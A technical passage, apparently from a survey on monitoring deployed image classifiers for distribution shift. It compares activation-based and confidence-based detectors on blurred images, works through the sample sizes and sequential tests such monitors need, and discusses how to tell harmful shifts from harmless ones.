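The MAGDiff paper doesn't report accuracy alongside any of its power figures, and its results are hard to compare with other studies of blur. Cavey and colleagues' digit network lost about 7 points of accuracy at σ = 1, which few people would call minimal. Either most of the blurs in the MAGDiff study were lighter than that, or its network was less affected by them.

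The share of altered images affects the results here too. If blurring every digit lowered accuracy by 2 points, the half-blurred set in the table above would lose only 1 point. An operator whose camera goes out of focus would normally receive only blurred images. Accuracy would then fall by the full amount, and the gap between the curves would be twice as large and therefore much easier to detect.

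MAGDiff detected blur reliably only when the blur was strong enough and the sample large enough. On MNIST with half the digits blurred, it exceeded 90 percent power at intensity IV with 200 images and at intensity VI with 100, but never at intensity II. The clearest example of a harmless but detectable shift is therefore moderate or strong blur on digits, tested with a few hundred images.

### Blurred colour photographs

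Arnal and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used a version of ResNet18 for each dataset, with 81 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 percent on Imagenette. ResNet18 has only one dense layer, so they used that layer for MAGDiff. They blurred half of the CIFAR-10 images and all of the Imagenette images.

| Dataset and intensity | MAGDiff, 200 images | BBSD, 200 images | MAGDiff, 1,000 images | BBSD, 1,000 images |
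|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, II | 49.5% | 11.1% | 100% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, IV | 89.6% | 35.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VI | 96.1% | 85.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Imagenette, II | 40.6% | 7.0% | 99.9% | 18.2% |
| Imagenette, IV | 67.9% | 6.3% | 100% | 26.9% |
| Imagenette, VI | 89.9% | 6.9% | 100% | 46.8% |

MAGDiff was ahead in nearly all of these cases, by a wide margin on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 with 200 images, its lead was much smaller at intensity VI than at II or IV. With 20 images, BBSD was slightly ahead at VI (8.9 against 6.3 percent).

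Blur usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *ODF-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising degraded images, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 75.3 percent under defocus blur, 67.4 under motion blur and 52.3 under frosted glass blur, averaged over five strengths. When predictions change that much, confidence vectors should change too, which may be why BBSD caught up at the highest intensity.

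The Imagenette result is closer to the MNIST one, since BBSD barely detected blur that MAGDiff detected easily. But the Imagenette accuracies aren't printed, so it is unclear whether the blur reduced the classifier's accuracy.

### How fair the comparison with BBSD is

On MNIST, BBSD raised alarms far less often than the significance level allows. For blur at intensity II, it raised at most two in 1,500 trials at each sample size. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent should raise about 75, even when the shift is too weak to detect. BBSD's actual false-alarm rate was therefore probably around 0.1 percent or lower, while MAGDiff's may have been as high as 4 percent. In effect, BBSD needed stronger evidence than MAGDiff to raise an alarm.

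The Bonferroni correction doesn't fully explain this. It is most conservative when all ten tests always agree, and even then the overall false-alarm rate would be about that of a single test, 0.5 percent, or seven or eight alarms in 1,500 trials. Rounding may also contribute. When a network is very confident, its confidence can round to exactly the same value for many digits, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises fewer false alarms when many values are tied.

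The stricter standard probably accounts for part of MAGDiff's lead on MNIST but not all of it. For a single Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, cutting the false-alarm rate from 4 to 0.1 percent raises the gap required for detection by about 40 percent. Because the required gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, offsetting this increase takes about twice as many images. On blurred digits, BBSD needed five to more than ten times as many images as MAGDiff for similar power. This calculation is inferred from the published figures, and a proper check would use clean images to set both detectors' false-alarm rates to exactly 5 percent.

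The results on colour photographs support the same conclusion. On Imagenette and CIFAR-10, BBSD raised alarms in about 2 to 5 percent of trials with small samples and weak blur, so its false-alarm rate was close to normal. MAGDiff still had much more power on these datasets with samples of 200.

A bigger limitation is that BBSD was the only competitor. Arnal and colleagues chose it because it had the best average results in the benchmark of Rabanser and colleagues, but that benchmark covered noise, geometric changes, adversarial perturbations and missing classes, not blur. On MNIST, BBSD was clearly a weak choice for detecting blur. Arnal and colleagues did not try a test on the pixels, where even a simple measure of sharpness might have worked very well, or a maximum mean discrepancy test on the activations.

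They also didn't compare MAGDiff with a distance between activations that leaves out the outgoing weights. The experiments therefore show that activations can reveal more about blur than confidence vectors do, but not whether the activation graph itself adds anything.

### Earlier results on harmless and weak shifts

Rabanser and colleagues had already found a detectable shift that didn't lower a classifier's accuracy. They used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. The old data contained views from 0 to 175 degrees and the new data views from 180 to 355 degrees, so the far side of each object was new to the classifier. Their tests detected this shift and found none when all the angles were shuffled together. They concluded that the classifier could safely be used despite the shift.

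This differs from blur because the new photographs show different views rather than degraded versions of the old ones. Accuracy probably held up because many objects have similar colours and outlines from the front and the back. Another example from the same paper is an unintended shift between MNIST's training and test sets, whose sixes differ slightly. Arnal and colleagues avoided this difference by drawing both samples from the test set.

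Rabanser and colleagues also found that output-based tests have trouble detecting weak noise. The table shows how often BBSD detected noise of three strengths, averaged over MNIST and CIFAR-10 and over trials in which 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images were altered.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 13% | 23% | 37% |
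| 100 | 63% | 87% | 100% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 255, noise with a standard deviation of 1 is invisible to people and very unlikely to affect accuracy. BBSD's failure to detect this noise may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the classifier still works, but it does matter to someone checking whether a camera has begun to fail.

### Experiments since 2025

Pullu and colleagues reran part of this benchmark in 2026. They reproduced the results for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels, the same tests on random combinations of pixels, and maximum mean discrepancy, with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points. They did not rerun BBSD, the baseline MAGDiff was meant to beat, so its results still come from the earlier studies.

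In their results, tests on raw pixels needed more images to detect noise when a smaller share of the images was altered. The median p-value fell below 0.05 with 50 images when noise affected all of them, with 200 when it affected half, and with 10,000 when it affected a tenth.

The same pixel tests missed most adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, both kinds of Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected none of them, and maximum mean discrepancy detected 7 percent. In the original benchmark, BBSD detected adversarial perturbations in 83 percent of runs with 1,000 images, averaged over CIFAR-10 and MNIST. A test on inputs can therefore miss a shift that ruins accuracy, even though a test on outputs usually detects it. With slight blur, tests on outputs detect the shift less often than tests on inputs.

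Yeh and Yang tested their activation-graph method on altered Fashion-MNIST images. They added random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of one third of the full brightness range, and then raised the average brightness in small steps, up to half the range. The comparison set had the same noise without the extra brightness, so the test had to detect the brightening. They repeated the test 100 times at each step, and it raised alarms more often as the images became brighter. The paper shows this result only as a curve and doesn't report the network's accuracy on these images, so readers can't tell which shifts were harmless.

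They then trained more networks on images with added noise and repeated the test. They interpret a lower share of alarms as a sign that a network has become more robust. By this measure, mild noise during training made networks more robust, while strong noise could make them less robust. But if training makes a network's activations react less to a change, an operator will also find it harder to detect the change from those activations. Such training can require altering only a small share of the images. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues got most of the improvement in test loss on fully blurred CIFAR-10 images by blurring just 5 percent of the training images. They didn't run a shift detector, so it is unknown how much such training would reduce MAGDiff's sensitivity.

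In other recent work, the change in the activations closely followed the loss of accuracy. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to classify CIFAR-10 images and tested it on samples of 200 images with standard corruptions. They linked images whose representations in the last encoder layer were close together, so that chains of links formed clusters. For each class, they then calculated the share of its images in the class's largest cluster.

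| Corruption | Strength (of 5) | Accuracy | Number of clusters | Share in largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 33 | 87% |
| Fog | 1 | 95.2% | 30 | 88% |
| Fog | 3 | 92.2% | 34 | 83% |
| Fog | 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 53% |
| Motion blur | 1 | 93.8% | 34 | 84% |
| Motion blur | 3 | 85.7% | 76 | 62% |
| Motion blur | 5 | 81.8% | 94 | 52% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 69% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 37% |

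Across all 13 conditions that Athreya and Rosen report, including JPEG compression, the correlation between accuracy and this share is about 0.96. The classes mostly broke into small, separate groups and did not merge. Light fog changed neither the accuracy nor the clusters much, so this measure would not detect it.

This doesn't contradict the MAGDiff results. The measure records how well the classes stay clustered, which is closely related to what the classifier needs to answer correctly. A blur could move every representation in the same direction and leave the clusters intact, and a two-sample test could still detect it. Athreya and Rosen ran no such test, so their results don't show whether light fog was detectable.

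Calculating the measure requires the correct label of every image, although they describe it as a way to indicate damage without measuring accuracy. Anyone who has those labels can measure accuracy directly. Counting the clusters doesn't require labels, but the method normally uses them to choose how close two images must be to count as linked.

Athreya and Rosen also changed the network while keeping the images the same. They compressed the transformer by storing its weights as 8-bit integers, which lowered its accuracy from 96 to 94 percent, a difference of four images in 200. In the second-to-last encoder layer, the share of images in their class's largest cluster fell from 71 to 61 percent. A compressed ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 89.5 percent, although its cluster diagrams changed visibly. An operator who compresses or updates a classifier should therefore record the reference activations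 again. Otherwise, a monitor may raise an alarm when only the network has changed.

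## How many images or labels are needed to notice a shift

The number of images needed to notice a shift depends on what the operator measures. A shift that takes 25,000 labelled images to detect from accuracy may take fewer than a hundred unlabelled images to detect from activations. The example below uses invented numbers, chosen so that accuracy falls from 98.6 to 98.3 percent, as in the earlier count of blurred digits.

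### The same shift measured in three ways

Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift lowers their mean from 2.20 to 2.12. Accuracy is the share of margins above zero, so it falls from 98.61 percent to 98.30 percent. Suppose also that the shift moves the representations along one hidden direction by half a standard deviation.

For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the sample size depends on the constant (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formulas. To tell apart two proportions p₁ and p₂, such as two accuracies, each side needs

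n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

and to tell apart two means that differ by d standard deviations, each side needs

n = 2 × 7.85 / d²

| Quantity compared | Change | Images per side | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.61% to 98.30% | about 25,000 | yes |
| Mean margin | 0.08 standard deviations | about 2,450 | yes |
| One hidden direction | 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | no |

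The classifier makes about 350 mistakes on 25,000 images from before the shift and about 425 on 25,000 images from after it. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 28 from chance alone, so a smaller sample would often miss the change. At ten seconds a label, one person would need about 70 hours to label the 25,000 new images.

Comparing margins takes a tenth as many images as comparing accuracies because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. Peacock, Lo and Sauzet (2015), in *Making core outcomes more clinically meaningful*, note the same problem in clinical trials, where reducing a continuous measurement to a yes or no requires a larger sample. The increase is unusually large here because so few images lie near the decision boundary. For a classifier that was right about half the time, comparing accuracies would take only about 1.6 times as many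 images as comparing margins.

Computing the true margin requires the correct label, but the gap between the two highest scores can be computed without it and equals the margin whenever the classifier is right. In a two-class version of the example, the gap is the absolute value of the margin, and comparing mean gaps takes about 2,490 unlabelled images per side, almost the same number as for margins. The gap can be misleading if a shift makes the network confidently wrong, because the margin then falls while the gap grows.

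The hidden direction needs fewer images only because the example assumes that it moved further, by half a standard deviation. If it had moved by 0.08 standard deviations, it would also have needed 2,450 images. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer* that halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so a movement of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 250 images. The assumed half a standard deviation is a guess, though not an unreasonable one, since MAGDiff often detected the stronger blurs on MNIST with 100 or 200 images.

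An operator also rarely knows in advance which direction will move. With a Bonferroni correction for ten candidate directions, the number of images needed rises from 63 to 107. For 1,024 candidates, the number of activations in the chest X-ray networks, it rises to about 190. Searching a whole layer therefore takes only about three times as many images as testing one known direction, provided that one of the candidates moves by half a standard deviation.

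All of these figures assume equal samples on both sides. If the reference sample is so large that its sampling error hardly matters, the number of new images needed roughly halves, to about 12,000 for accuracy, 1,230 for margins and 31 for the hidden direction. Treating a small reference sample as if it were exact can greatly increase false alarms. For the population stability index with five categories and equal samples, Ba (2026) calculates in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to about 31 percent.

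### When a significant difference doesn't matter

By the same formulas, a test with a million images on each side has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.004 standard deviations in an activation's mean. Two batches collected in different months will rarely match that closely, so a monitor with enough data will raise an alarm almost every time. These alarms are correct, since the distributions do differ, but most of them are useless.

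In *The ASA Statement on p values* (March 2016), the American Statistical Association warned against assuming that statistically significant results are important. A tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and a large effect can produce an unimpressive one if the sample is small. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) gives a related example of a model performance estimate that is off by only 0.001 but can still fail a significance test with p below 0.001.

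An effect size measures the difference in units that don't depend on the number of images. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) lists Cohen's d among the effect sizes that engineers use when they test for drift. Cohen's d, the d in the formula above, is the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations. By Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although Naqvi and colleagues stress that these labels depend on the field.

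In the worked example, the hidden direction has a medium effect size of 0.5, while the margin's is only 0.08. Yet the movement along the hidden direction might not affect the classifier's answers at all. Operators can use effect sizes to avoid alarms about trivial movements, but a large movement in the activations is not necessarily important.

For that the operator needs a tolerance, stated in terms of something that matters. *A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion* (2021) discusses tests of whether a difference exceeds a minimum practically significant distance, instead of whether it is exactly zero. Suppose an operator can accept a loss of one percentage point in accuracy and measures a loss of 0.31 points. The conclusion depends on the 95 percent confidence interval:

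| Labelled images per side | Interval for the loss, in points | Significant loss? | One-point loss ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.8 to 1.4 | no | no |
| 3,000 | −0.3 to 0.9 | no | yes |
| 25,000 | 0.1 to 0.5 | yes | yes |

With either 3,000 or 25,000 images, the operator can conclude that any loss of accuracy is tolerable, although the test finds a significant loss only with 25,000. If the true loss is 0.31 points, about 5,000 labelled images per side give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss of a full point. Showing that accuracy has changed at all takes about five times as many.

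Fixed thresholds on a drift index are meant to detect shifts without labels. By industry convention, a population stability index below 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba objects that the error rates of these cut-offs depend on the sample sizes and the number of categories. With ten categories, the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate is 0.34 with 100 images in each sample and 0.0034 with 10,000. An index of 0.01 would therefore be highly significant with the larger samples, even though it counts as little change under the convention. Ba also derives how much the estimated index varies when there is drift, which lets an operator report the index with a margin of error, though this does not show whether the drift does any harm.

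### Window size and delay

A deployed monitor usually tests the most recent N images, called a window. A larger window gives the test more power but takes longer to fill. A camera that takes ten pictures an hour fills a 63-image window in about six hours and a 25,000-image window in 104 days.

A shift usually begins partway through a window, and the mix of old and new images weakens the signal, as in the half-blurred MNIST sets. If windows don't overlap, the first one with only new images ends between one and two window lengths after the change. Overlapping windows allow earlier checks but require more tests.

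Almansour and Tonguz found that detectors generally improved as windows grew from 16 to 64 aerial photographs, but by widely varying amounts. The Cramér-von Mises test in Alibi-Detect, an open-source library, already did well with 16. Another library, NannyML, has a test of the Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms. That test detected few shifts in small windows and improved as the windows grew. Almansour and Tonguz give the detection rates only as charts. The same detector also behaved differently on other networks and other collections of photographs, so a window size that works in one system may fail in another.

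Their results for single photographs help explain why 16 can be enough. Using a third library, PyTorch-OOD, they scored each photograph separately, and the best score separated familiar photographs from shifted ones with an AUC of only 77 percent, which is too weak to judge one photograph. If such scores follow bell curves of equal width, the means of the two curves differ by about 1.06 standard deviations, and the formula for means then gives about 14 photographs per side as enough to detect the shift.

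This shift was much larger than a slight blur, however. It lowered the accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, from 98.2 to 84.4 percent. By the formula for proportions, roughly 60 labelled photographs per side would be enough to notice a loss of that size, but a smaller loss would take many more. A window of 16 therefore doesn't indicate how large a window a monitor needs to detect shifts that hardly affect accuracy.

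Computing time adds to the delay. Almansour and Tonguz measured only computing time and left out the time needed to fill the window, because that depends on how fast images arrive. The same Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, designed a detector whose computing time doesn't grow with the size of the reference sample. Before monitoring starts, it finds ten confidence thresholds and a lower limit on the share of normal images whose confidence should exceed each one. During monitoring, it tests whether the share of images in the window above each threshold falls below its limit. With a simulated reference sample of a million images and a window of ten, one check took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the confidence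 vector.

An operator can avoid much of that gap by sorting the reference values once and storing them, instead of sorting them again for every window. The new detector also responds only when confidence falls, so it would probably miss a blur that leaves confidence almost unchanged.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also show how detection improves with window size. They fed noisy, rotated, zoomed and adversarially perturbed images, as well as unusual photographs, to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and measured how well each method separated shifted windows from clean ones. The table gives the AUC in percent for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests.

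| Images in the window | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence vector | 61 | 73 | 87 | 89 | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| Penultimate layer | 72 | 68 | 81 | 75 | 76 | 84 | 86 |

The new detector reached 78, 88 and 95 percent with 10, 20 and 50 images. Surprisingly, the penultimate layer did worse than the confidence vector in every window larger than ten, the opposite of the MAGDiff result for blurred digits. The changes here didn't include blur, and several of them, especially adversarial perturbations, strongly affect the predictions. Correcting for about 2,000 activations also makes each test strict. Monitoring activations therefore doesn't always take fewer images, and the worked example's figure of 63 images applies only to a shift that changes some activations by a large amount.

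### Repeated tests and sequential tests

False alarms add up even with one test a day, and many detectors for data streams test far more often. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran several of these detectors with default settings on 10,000 simulated streams. Each stream had 2,500 stable observations followed by an abrupt change. The detectors monitored a model's prediction errors, so they needed the true outcomes.

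| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 |
| PITMonitor (Farran's method) | 3.8% | 77 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 |

KSWIN repeats a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a sliding window. The short delays of the top two detectors are not very informative, because they were measured only on the few streams without an earlier false alarm. ADWIN did best on both measures, but it has no false alarm guarantee for a stream of unlimited length, whereas PITMonitor has less than a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

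Sequential tests get this guarantee from the betting scheme described earlier. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 unit and, on each image, stakes everything on one activation lying above the reference median. The money is multiplied by 1.38 if it does and by 0.62 if it doesn't. Without a shift, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so a bettor who plans to stop at 20 units still has 1 unit on average, and at most one run in 20 can reach 20 units.

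If the activation moves up by half a standard deviation, 69 percent of images lie above the old median. The bettor's money then typically grows by about 8 percent per image and passes 20 after some 40 images. A single test with an equally well-known reference needs 31 images for 80 percent power, so protection against repeated looks takes fairly few extra images here. The example assumes that the bettor knows the direction and size of the movement, whereas a real monitor has to estimate both as images arrive.

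Before any shift, this bettor loses nearly 8 percent of its money per image and would have almost none left when a shift finally came. Farran therefore divides the initial stake among bets that begin at different times, giving a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)) to the bet that begins at image τ. These shares add up to one, so the total is still a fair game. But the bet that begins at image 1,000 gets only about a millionth of the stake and may have to grow 20-million-fold, which takes up to 5.6 times as many images as growing 20-fold.

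*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* measured a similar slowdown for its own test. With 1,000 reference values and a shift of two standard deviations, the test reached 80 percent detection after 11 observations if the shift was there from the start, and after 113 if it followed about 4,000 observations without a shift.

Some monitors instead limit how often false alarms occur. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) controls the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. The guarantee becomes exact only as the reference sample grows, but 30 reference observations gave effective control in the paper's experiments. Monitors that kept updating their estimate of the shift's direction detected it sooner than fixed ones with the same level of false alarms.

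Some sequential tests add every new observation to the reference sample, which can delay detection. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that after a shift, the shifted observations enter the reference, and later ones begin to look normal. In the predictive-rank study, a test whose reference grew from 20 clean images needed 176 images to reach 80 percent detection of the strongest CIFAR-10 corruptions, while a test with a fixed reference of 20 clean images needed 28.

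A fixed reference sets its own limit, because endless new images reveal nothing more about the old ones. The study proves that for bell-shaped data with n reference values and a shift of d standard deviations, no test that controls false alarms for every possible distribution can have power above

Φ(√n · d − 1.645)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. For a shift of half a standard deviation and 20 reference images, the limit is 72 percent, even if monitoring never stops. Power of 80 percent requires at least 25 reference images for the hidden direction in the worked example, and about 970 for the margin.

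### Neighbouring images

Both the sample-size formulas and these sequential guarantees assume that images are independent of one another when nothing has changed. Consecutive video frames, or several X-rays from one patient, are not. Naqvi and colleagues give the usual correction for data that come in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation within a group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of 20 and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so an operator needs about 123 images instead of 63. Ignoring the grouping also causes more false alarms. If both samples are grouped this way, a test of means with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent has a true rate of about 16 percent.

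Nearly identical frames are worse, because a betting test counts the same chance fluctuation as new evidence each time it recurs. One remedy is to keep only frames far enough apart to be nearly independent. If that takes a gap of 100 frames, 63 usable images span about 6,300 frames, or three and a half minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

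## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

The main objection to shift alarms is that live data change all the time, mostly without hurting the classifier, so people will learn to ignore a detector that reacts to every change. Suppose a group of cameras goes through 100 shifts in a year, and five of them lower accuracy enough to matter. If a detector catches all 100, staff will investigate 95 harmless shifts. Responding to an alarm can also be expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that an alarm may lead an operator to retrain or replace the model, so they test whether performance has fallen too far instead of whether the data have changed.

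### Defining harm

A shift is harmful if it worsens a chosen performance measure by more than a chosen tolerance. Give each answer a loss between 0 and 1, and let the risk R be the average loss over a whole distribution. With R₀ for the old data, R₁ for the new data and ε for the tolerance, a shift is harmful if

R₁ > R₀ + ε

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate. If a digit classifier has an accuracy of 98.6 percent and the tolerated rise in error is one percentage point, a shift is harmful once the error rate exceeds 2.4 percent.

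Whether a shift counts as harmful can depend on the measure used. In the first section's example, lowering one logit reduced the confidence in the correct class from 0.844 to 0.665 but left the answer right. Zhang and colleagues also use a squared loss, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the confidence vector and the correct answer. In this example it rises from 0.02 to 0.09. If every image changed in this way, the shift would be harmless to accuracy but harmful by the squared loss at a tolerance of 0.05. The size of a representation alarm may not show whether a shift is harmful either, since it did not predict Brier harm in the DenseNet chest X-ray classifiers.

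### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Two post offices could receive exactly the same mix of digit images, even though local writing habits in one have changed the correct label for a tenth of the images. A monitor that uses only the images has the same chance of raising an alarm in both. If its false-alarm rate is 5 percent in the unchanged office, its power to detect the shift in the other is also only 5 percent, however many images it uses.

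In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (August 2026) used data on forest plots and their types of tree cover. Oda swapped the labels of two easily confused types in a border region containing 22 percent of the data. Two measures of change in the inputs, one of them maximum mean discrepancy, stayed at zero. A measure that also used the labels detected the swap at nine standard deviations.

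To compute this measure, Oda trains two classifiers to guess which dataset an example came from. One gets only the input x, while the other also gets the label y. The measure D is the difference between their average losses on held-out examples:

D = loss(x) − loss(x, y)

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right dataset. If the inputs haven't changed, the classifier without labels can only guess, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The classifier with labels can do better only on inputs whose labels differ between the datasets. If the labels are unambiguous and differ on 22 percent of inputs, its lowest possible loss is 0.78 × 0.693 = 0.541. D is then 0.152, and dividing it by ln 2 recovers the 22 percent.

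Blur would make this measure almost useless on raw pixels. The more easily a classifier can identify the dataset from the inputs alone, the less the labels can help it. Sharp and blurred digits are so easy to tell apart that D would be close to zero whether or not the blur had changed the correct labels. Oda recommends treating such cases as undecided.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a harsher test on CALD, their label-free detector for tabular data, by reassigning the class labels of new data without changing the inputs. This lowered classifier accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of ten datasets, CALD's AUC stayed within about 3 points of its value without a shift. The exception was the forest data, where their sampling method had also slightly changed the inputs.

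If the inputs change, an operator can sometimes estimate the new error rate from old labels. Suppose a classifier gets 1 percent of thin digits wrong and 3 percent of thick ones. Its error rate is 1.8 percent when 60 percent of the digits are thin, and 2.8 percent when only 10 percent are. The operator can measure the new mix without labels. The calculation assumes that the correct label for a given image hasn't changed and that the old data contain enough images of each kind. The second assumption fails if the new digits are blurred and the old ones were all sharp. Without new labels, the operator must then assume something about how the classifier behaves on blurred images.

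### Tracking the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a test for operators who can obtain labels for new data. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the monitor works as follows:

1. Use labelled old data to compute an upper bound U₀ on the old error rate.
2. After each new batch of labels, update the average error rate since monitoring began and compute a lower bound L on its true value.
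3. Raise an alarm when L > U₀ + ε.

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, which means they all hold at once with a chosen probability, however long the monitoring lasts. The operator can therefore check after every batch. If U₀ and the sequence each have at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising an alarm without a harmful shift is at most 10 percent.

This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including a change in the correct labels. It requires labels for an independently drawn random sample of the new images and a loss with known upper and lower limits.

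The bounds can make a small tolerance hard to use. A simple choice for U₀ is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)) to the error rate measured on n old images. For 10,000 images this is 1.2 points. If the digit classifier's measured error rate is 1.4 percent and the tolerance is one point, the monitor raises an alarm only when there is evidence that the error rate is above 3.6 percent. A bound that used the fact that mistakes are rare, which Hoeffding's inequality does not, would add only about 0.2 points.

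Averaging over the whole monitoring period also delays alarms. If the error rate rises by 5 points after 1,000 harmless batches, the average takes about 250 more batches to exceed a tolerance of one point, even if the operator knows every batch's error rate exactly. The test is therefore better suited to detecting lasting damage than sudden failures late in a system's life.

### Making a few labels go further

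Labelling every new image is often too expensive. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended error tracking to operators who have a few labels and many unlabelled images. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, uses a second model to produce synthetic labels, then uses the true labels to correct the resulting estimate:

estimated error = synthetic error on unlabelled images + (true error − synthetic error) on labelled images

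The synthetic error is the share of images on which the classifier disagrees with the labelling model. Suppose it is 5 percent on 1,000 unlabelled images. On 50 labelled images, the classifier disagrees with the labelling model on 6 percent and with the true labels on 8 percent. The synthetic error is 2 percentage points too low on the labelled images, so the corrected error estimate for the classifier is 5 + (8 − 6) = 7 percent.

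This correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the labelling model is. A good labelling model also makes the estimate less variable. For example, each step might use one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, with true and synthetic error rates both at 10 percent. If the true and synthetic losses differ on 3 percent of images, the variance of each step's estimate falls from 0.09 to about 0.036, but if they differ on 9 percent, it rises to 0.096. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the synthetic losses by a weight that they estimate from earlier steps. With a weight of zero, the method becomes ordinary error tracking.

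The false-alarm guarantee is the same as for error tracking and requires no assumption about the labelling model's quality. The method needs at least one true label at each step, and the labelled and unlabelled images must come from the same distribution.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images and gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true average error passed the tolerance at about step 600. Their method, which uses synthetic labels, raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for ordinary error tracking. This shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160, a modest improvement. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, which uses no labels, raised no alarm during the run. In these results, the probability of a false alarm was limited to 25 percent over the whole run, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

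Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. In an experiment with a language model that answers questions, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the least accurate of five labelling models and at step 450 with the most accurate, GPT-4.1. The average error had passed the tolerance at step 280.

A classifier can serve as its own labelling model, but not for estimating the error rate, because its labels always match its predictions. With the squared loss, its confidence provides some information. In the noise experiment, using this information triggered the alarm at about step 760 instead of about step 790.

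### Labelling only the most unusual images

Rabanser and colleagues ask an expert to label the images that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier is accurate on these images, they consider the shift probably harmless.

The check is a heuristic and has no guaranteed error rate. Suppose a lens fault affects 1 percent of images and makes the classifier misclassify half of them. The expert would probably label mostly damaged images and find an error rate near 50 percent, even though overall accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. The check can also miss harm if the images most recognisable as blurred are thick zeros that remain easy to classify, while most of the new mistakes are among 4s and 9s.

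The expert labels a selected group, so the operator can't use these labels directly to track the overall error rate or correct synthetic labels. The operator needs a separate random sample for either task.

### Estimating errors without new labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) adapts error tracking to work without new labels. The method trains an error estimator on old labelled data to predict where the classifier goes wrong, then uses those predictions in place of the true errors. If the estimator has learned that the classifier often confuses faint digits, for example, it will predict more errors when more faint digits arrive. But if blur causes mistakes that were rare in the old data, the predicted error rate may not change.

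Zhang and colleagues note that label-free monitors of this type can guarantee a false-alarm rate only under calibration assumptions that are hard to check, and that these monitors typically need many samples.

Average confidence is a simpler error estimator that needs no extra training. A calibrated classifier is right 95 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.95, for example, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. A fall in average confidence from 0.98 to 0.95 therefore suggests that accuracy has dropped by three percentage points. The estimate is reliable only if the classifier stays calibrated on the new data, which the operator can't verify without labels. If the classifier becomes confidently wrong, average confidence doesn't fall.

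### Models trained to disagree

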